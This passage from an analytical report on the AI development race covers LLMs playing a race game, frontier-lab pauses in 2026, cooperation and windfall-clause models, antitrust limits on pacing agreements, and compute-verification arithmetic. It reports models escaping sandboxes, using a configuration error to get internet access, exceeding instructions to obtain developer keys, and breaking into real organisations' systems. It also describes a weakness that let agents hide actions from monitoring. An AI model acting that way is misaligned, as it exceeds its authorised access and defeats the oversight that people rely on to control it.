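| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Neither people nor any of these language models come close to behaving as the theory predicts, which should lower confidence in the theoretical race models' sharp thresholds. The Gemini models did become more careful as the risk rose, but the two small OpenAI models hardly reacted.

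Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It played Unsafe on almost every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%, and its overall rate of 33% implies that it also played Safe at 60%. This pattern gives the two players the highest combined payoff, because mutual Unsafe play is worth slightly more than mutual restraint at 10% and far less at the higher levels. The result is good for cooperation, but cooperating was probably easy because Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which makes the same choices. These races don't show how it would play against a reckless model such as Gemini.

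Pham and colleagues emphasise that people were more varied than any model. They sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while both Claude models' games fell almost entirely into two patterns that start with both sides playing Safe. This contrast is less surprising than it sounds, because the human sample contains 340 different people and each model's sample is one system playing 60 times.

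Players who chose Unsafe about equally often could also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the information that helped predict the model's next move, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, but played Unsafe much less often.

It isn't clear that the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time. Its share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models would probably do better, but nobody has checked whether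 the seven played cautiously on purpose or because they misunderstood the game.

Instructions changed behaviour far more than the race did. A separate test varied how the prompt described the company's executive, in six steps from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, the agents' caution may depend mostly on what the company tells them.

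Only the two small OpenAI models were tested in races with more than two players, with ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe much more often than in two-player races, where it averaged about 55%, but the extra rivals may not be the reason, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

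Falling behind had no consistent effect in these larger races either. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the most reckless players in those races had taken the lead by playing Unsafe earlier.

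### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

The companies face real stakes, but there is no control group to compare them with, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which everyone slowed down.

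Fudenberg and Koh read this as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. That would make the race between companies a trust dilemma. But the answers fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because neither man committed his company to anything and the interviewer didn't ask whether Google or Anthropic would secretly carry on once the others had stopped.

Their employees describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Many of the signatories can see that pressure from the inside, so their statement is better evidence than an executive's answer on a stage. But it is still testimony, and it doesn't show that companies are unable to resist the pressure.

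### What the companies did

In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its safety standards because its rivals have lowered theirs or might do so. The main events of 2026 point in both directions:

| When | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own | Competition |
| July to August | OpenAI paused some of its training | The attack on Hugging Face |
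| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Agents that got around their restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

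Anthropic's policy change in February is the best evidence for a race to the bottom. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new policy removed that promise, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a developer with a small lead takes few safety precautions. But a change in what Anthropic promises for the future doesn't by itself show that it made any particular model less safe.

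OpenAI's safety framework has included a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and must announce the adjustment. Many people in the experiment behaved in much the same way, becoming more likely to play Unsafe after the other player did. Two companies with such clauses could both stay careful indefinitely, or one could wrongly conclude that the other had lowered its safeguards and loosen its own requirements, leading the other to do the same.

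Such a mistake is possible because the companies know little about each other's precautions. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence on the other side. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said this pause lasted two weeks.

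Accounts of OpenAI's September pause agree that it followed an incident but differ about which one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects it with agents that had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. In one case the agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, but they retrieved only public information.

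The pause was also short. OpenAI announced it on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents look for ways out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

Outsiders can't confirm how much safer OpenAI became. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

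Shelving the release was probably a greater loss to OpenAI than a week without training, because it affected a product due in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since appeared, so the decision delayed OpenAI's next model without stopping the series.

Anthropic's pause in August also came after problems. For several weeks, it stopped using its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise for rewards. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

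### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision in November is harder to attribute to an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, and that Amodei called the step proactive. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said Anthropic mainly needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

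A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice in this industry, because it is nearly as long as the typical model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index, and OpenAI is close enough to Anthropic, behind or ahead, to benefit. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. That would hurt the company more, because customers notice a missing product sooner than a late training run.

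Anthropic's six-week delay looks like more than a gesture, judging by details in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees due to follow, and said it had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But research continues on a smaller scale, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its share listing had raised $81.3 billion, so it can afford to wait more easily than most of its competitors.

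Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If the company trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of each cycle, and other work could continue meanwhile. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small first step.

Anthropic therefore did in November roughly what it had stopped promising to do in February, at a time when it was level with OpenAI on one newsletter's scoreboard. This counts against the strongest version of the race to the bottom, in which no company without a clear lead can risk slowing down. But this is only one case, and Anthropic could reverse its decision at any time because it isn't bound by a pledge.

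### Competition or incidents

Four of the five cautious steps in the table followed an incident or a bad test result. Competition seems to have had more influence on what the companies would promise in advance. Both patterns fit a company that is as careful as it thinks it can be without falling behind, since an embarrassing break-in makes carelessness more damaging to the company. Teknisk Ukeblad notes that politicians and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down, so OpenAI may have paused partly to protect itself.

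Nobody can observe how long the pauses would have lasted without rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it ended the pause within a week. That may have been enough time to fix the problem, or as long as the company felt able to wait. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, so there should be more cases to compare.

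Pausing after incidents works only if the first serious incident is small enough to learn from, as the break-ins of 2026 were. To avoid the catastrophes that worry Tegmark and Amodei, a company would have to stop before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is the only step in the table that may be an example.

There is little sign so far that one company's restraint spreads to others, as Unsafe moves seemed to spread in the experiment. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but neither Lotz nor NDTV Profit reports a matching delay at OpenAI. The industry as a whole didn't slow down after Amodei's appeal in September either, and by Amar Ujala's count, major releases became more frequent in October and November.

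Almost all of this record comes from two companies at the front of the race, where, according to the 2013 model, developers have the most room to take precautions. It is therefore weak evidence about developers further behind, such as xAI or the Chinese companies, which may be under more pressure to take risks.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If a rival releases a stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting.

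## Cooperation between developers

Anthropic would find it easier to keep waiting in January if its rivals had promised to wait too, but by early December 2026 none of them seemed to have done so. The leading companies were cooperating in weaker ways, and several people had proposed stronger forms of cooperation.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would do better if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. They argue that a company is more likely to cooperate if:

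- it trusts the others to cooperate
- it gains a lot when everyone cooperates
- it loses little if it cooperates and a rival doesn't
- it gains little by cheating on a rival that cooperates
- it would suffer if nobody cooperated

The last four conditions are about payoffs, and together they determine how much trust a company needs. Let $R$ be its payoff if both companies hold back, $T$ if it races alone, $P$ if both race and $S$ if only its rival races. If $R > T$ and $P > S$, holding back is the better choice when the company's confidence $q$ in its rival satisfies

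$$q > \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}.$$

With $R=4$, $T=3$, $P=2$ and $S=0$, the company has to be more than 67% confident that its rival will cooperate. If a rival's cheating hurt it less, so that $S$ rose to 1, the threshold would fall to 50%. But if $T$ is greater than $R$, as in a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes cooperating the better choice.

### From shared findings to a single project

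The mildest form of cooperation is to share safety findings and incident reports. Sharing a safety method makes precautions easier for every developer, which in the 2013 race model makes the winner safer. Reporting an incident lets rivals learn from it without having one themselves, and may convince them that racing is more dangerous than they thought, but they remain free to race.

Shared testing standards remove the advantage of skipping a test. If every company has to spend the same 30 days testing a new model, the delay doesn't change who is ahead. Companies can still compete on anything the tests don't cover, including models they use only internally.

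Outside evaluators who work inside a company mainly increase trust, because rivals no longer have to take the company's word for what it is doing. That may be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma cheating would also have to bring a penalty.

Agreed limits on the rate of progress restrict the race directly, but they make cheating more tempting, because a company that speeds up gains more ground when its rivals are moving slowly. The rivals have to discover the breach and respond before the company is too far ahead to catch.

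Companies could also pool their work in one project. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45 in the 2013 model, with enmity of 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.05 and chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the top two merge and the new company is only as capable as the old leader, its lead is 0.25 and its safety level rises to 0.5. If the second and third merge instead, the leader's safety level stays at 0.1, or falls if the merged company is more capable than the second was. In this model a merger makes the race safer only if it removes the leader's closest rival, and that merger also concentrates power the most.

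A company could have the same effect by dropping out and helping the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leader that believed this promise would have less reason to cut precautions. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, and companies in this race tend to think they are the careful one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. In September 2026, when Anthropic was about level with OpenAI, OpenAI's leaders spoke of AGI's arrival, but the company kept competing.

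### The windfall clause

Companies could instead keep competing but commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this "windfall clause" in 2020. Signing costs a company little in expected revenue because it may never earn such profits.

Bova and colleagues add the clause to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share $\tau$ of the prize. Companies value a donated prize at $1-w$, where a prize of their own is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A safe win is then worth $1-\tau w$, and it is better than a rival's safe win by $(1-\tau)e$. Dividing the second by the first gives the effective enmity,

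$$e' = \frac{(1-\tau)\,e}{1-\tau w},$$

which takes the place of $e$ in the formula for the leader's safety, so that $s^* = \min(1, D/e')$. The more the winner gives away, the less the runner-up gains by overtaking, and the more safety the leader can afford.

With a lead of $D=0.2$, $e=0.5$ and $w=0.2$, the results are:

| Share of the prize donated | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
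|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both companies gain from the clause, even the one that expects to pay. The leader does best by donating about 65%, which is just enough for full safety.

The companies don't need to value the good causes highly. In this example, the leader will sign if it considers a donated prize at most 71% as bad as a disaster. If its safety level without the clause were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the limit would rise to 91%. Bova and colleagues therefore find that companies have the strongest reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

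Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. This would let any one company block the clause by refusing to join. They also find that companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, but the winner may still refuse to pay. After a safe win, the winner in the third row could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping everything, and they acknowledge that a company with such profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

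The clause reduces the incentive to race by sharing the money the winner makes. It has less effect on companies that race because they fear what a rival would do with the technology, unless they can also share control of it.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body and independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The Indian newspaper Business Standard adds that the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if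 the risks became severe. In June, Amodei had asked for a stronger regulator, a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

Elon Musk suggested in a July interview that competitors review each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to find security flaws and a strong incentive to look for them. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find, and they would learn how far ahead the other company was. In the 2013 model of the AI race, that knowledge often makes the race more dangerous.

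The *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which would be useful in a trust dilemma. He also wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

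Amodei went further in September with a plan in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
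- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman had been moving in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. The Times of Israel reports that he welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. By pacing he meant progress that is still rapid but slower than it could be, though he didn't say how much slower.

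### What the companies had carried out by December

The companies have made the most progress on outside evaluation. Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls the exercise a pilot.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

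| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | What each assessment needs |
| Publication | No prior approval, but limited redactions | Varies by evaluator |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

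Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented it as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several companies signed that month, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn where OpenAI refused.

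METR now works with both leading companies, so it might be able to tell each whether the other was keeping a shared promise. So far, the companies have made no shared promise about pace.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks seemed to be about safety in general, not slowing development. By early December, no public sign had emerged of an agreed limit or a joint frontier project. Hassabis wanted his standards body running by the end of the year, but it doesn't appear to have opened.

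### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement on pace might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

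Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on that leniency could face years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

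The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement. Companies could also sign separate contracts with the same auditor, whose tests would trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. In all the stronger designs, he notes, the commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

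Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says legitimate collaboration on safety doesn't require one, and the division's current head has offered to meet any company with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also cites a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break the law. But that statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements.

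This helps explain why OpenAI sees no need for a waiver while Amodei wants one. OpenAI was talking about safety cooperation, but Amodei also wants limits on progress. He himself asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

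A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to press reports, the bill covers conversations that are probably already lawful and does not cover an agreement to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which was still unfinished on 1 December.

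Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress was not close to passing one. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a rewrite of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, but they don't mention a speed limit.

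### Protecting the companies already in front

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks they want barriers against challengers. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller companies share that concern. A company that helps write a safety test can influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

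Hassabis's answer is to exempt start-ups and academic systems and give independent experts control of the board. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These exemptions protect small companies only while they stay small. A newcomer that wants to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic would have to cross the threshold and meet the same requirements with less money.

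Limits on pace are harder to defend against this charge than tests are. If everyone advances at the same permitted rate, a company two months behind stays two months behind, which suits the leader. Letting trailing companies move faster would be fairer, but it would shorten the lead, and in the 2013 model that makes the race more dangerous. A government could at least set the limit, so that the companies that benefit from it don't set it themselves.

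### Promises before a share sale

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for restraint. Promising to slow down later requires little of a company now and may make it look responsible to investors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

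On the other hand, the calls for restraint weren't obviously good for business. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell that week and that investors' reactions give OpenAI and Anthropic a strong incentive not to slow down. OpenAI postponed its share sale, citing safety. Anthropic let METR's evaluators in before its own sale and delayed its next training run afterwards, when it no longer needed to impress buyers of new shares.

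OpenAI's record supports the sceptics more, because the access it gave evaluators in November was narrower than what Altman had promised. The company was also under outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued it around the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Public shareholders may also make restraint harder to sustain. Holland & Knight list directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement.

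### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and it would be hard to enforce against developers of open-weight models anywhere, since nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes it. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, whatever its origin, with access to the American market as the incentive. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether foreign companies would submit to American approval. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology, so he publishes his models.

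A partial agreement could still be useful, because in the 2013 model the leader's precautions depend on the closest rival that can still overtake it. If the leading American companies slowed down together, that rival would be an open-weight or Chinese developer some months behind, instead of another American company near the front. Developers outside the agreement that rely on copying the leaders would probably slow down too. The agreement would have to include every American company near the front, but in July Musk's xAI was the only major one that did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group.

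## What survival by agreement requires of states

American companies can make promises to one another, but they can't inspect a data centre in China or stop a government from building its own AI. If people can survive the race only together, the most important agreement is one between states.

### Seven conditions

"Collectively" is too vague to test. Before a state could stake its survival on an agreement, at least seven more specific things would have to be true:

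| Condition | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| A shared view of the danger | Each government fears the same outcome more than it fears losing the race |
| A limit that states can write down | Two inspectors with the same evidence would agree on whether someone had crossed it |
| Timely detection | Others learn of a breach before the cheater gains a decisive lead |
| A credible response | Others are able to stop the breach, and willing to |
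| Coverage | Neither released models nor hold-outs (capable actors outside the agreement) offer a way round the limit |
| A division of benefits | Each state does better inside the agreement than outside it |
| A rule for ending the restraint | States have settled in advance what would let development resume |

The limit could apply to computing power, capability or the rate of progress. Computing power is the easiest to measure, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, but it is only an indirect measure of the danger. Capability is a more direct measure, but a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it, and a model that recognises a test may not show everything it can do. A limit on the rate of progress needs a measure of progress that both governments accept.

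The limit negotiators choose also affects which country gains and which needs compensation. If nobody may train a model above a fixed size, China can catch up with the United States, but if everyone may improve by the same amount each year, China stays six to seven months behind.

Released models are a problem for any limit on training because nobody can recall them. If an agreement froze development tomorrow, models only a few months behind the frontier would still be available everywhere, and the longer governments wait, the more capable those models will be.

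### How long a secret training run takes

Suppose inspectors need $D$ days to discover a breach, governments need $R$ days to stop it, and the cheater needs $G$ days to gain a decisive lead. Detection comes early enough only if

$$D + R < G.$$

Nobody knows $G$, but it is easy to work out how long one large training run takes. Say a state secretly trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would start to cover a developer. It has 10,000 hidden chips that each deliver $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. The run takes

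$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 289 \text{ days}.$$

With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets shorter detection times for material that a state could turn into a bomb more quickly. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. With quarterly inspections, a 289-day training run would be inspected three times. A 29-day run could start and finish between two quarterly visits, and would just about fit between two monthly ones.

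Inspectors can only visit places they know about, though. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites it had declared. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 20% chance each month of finding a hidden data centre. They would find it before the 289-day run ended 88% of the time, but before the 29-day run ended only 19% of the time. (This is a little unfair to the agencies, because a larger site is easier to find. With cooling, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.)

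Better algorithms shorten the run, and therefore the longest safe gap between inspections. If a new method needs a third of the computing for the same capability, the two runs take 96 days and about 10 days, and the chance of finding the larger site in time falls from 19% to 7%.

States could respond by lowering the limit. *Keep the Future Human* would give an international agency that power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start much lower, with a ban on training above $10^{24}$ operations. But a lower limit takes less time to break:

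| Hidden chips | Time to $10^{26}$ operations | Time to $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

Visits, however frequent, would not be a reliable way to catch a three-day run in progress, so states would have to control the chips themselves. This is why Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Someone with 16 H100s would need five years to reach the lower limit.

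Existing smuggling shows how hard that could be to enforce. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the $3 billion of chips that seem to have reached China through Malaysia would amount to about 96,000 H100s, nearly enough for the 29-day run. The chips presumably went to many buyers, but a government could try to gather some of the chips in one place.

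None of these times is $G$. Companies have probably already trained models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and no one has gained a decisive advantage. A cheater would need several more advances and then time to turn capability into power, which gives the other side longer to react. The other side would have less time if AI systems did most of the research and each new model helped produce the next one faster.

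### What inspectors could check

Research on verification has become more concrete since 2025, though most of it is still proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks: finding AI chips, checking that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and checking that a model's test results are genuine.

New chips are the easiest to find, because few factories can make them. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips, so no single source would have to find them all.

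Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Data centres use the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, and an agreement would normally allow the second. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish the two uses, but engineers still have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses even harder to distinguish because much of it looks like ordinary use. The model produces enormous numbers of answers, and the developer then trains it on the successful ones.

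To check a test result, inspectors have to know that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. They also have to do this without learning enough to copy the model, or states will refuse to let them in.

Limits on computing power don't stop people from finding better algorithms, so researchers have begun to consider limits on research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how states could verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but leaves open exactly what the ban should cover. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. This is the least convincing part of the scheme, since a new algorithm may need only a few pages of mathematics and a handful of people who can keep a secret.

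Some research could also weaken the checks. A hundred groups with 16 chips each could together reach $10^{24}$ operations in 18 days if they could link their chips efficiently over the internet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives work on such decentralised training methods as an example of research that states might want to prohibit for this reason.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. But both sides would need to trust the monitoring system, and the agreement would exist partly because nobody knew how to make such systems trustworthy.

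### Four designs

| Design | What states give up | When the restraint ends |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | When people can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades |
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement | Around 2040 |
| Threatened sabotage | Attempts to dominate through AI | No set date |
| Joint project | Frontier development outside the project | When the partners decide |

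Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Their draft agreement puts the United States and China on an Executive Council that can admit other powerful states. Developers would need approval for any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, and larger runs would be banned. Companies had already passed that limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models.

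They estimate that a deal between the United States and China might hold for only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Other countries that joined would therefore get security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and those that didn't could face sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their AI projects.

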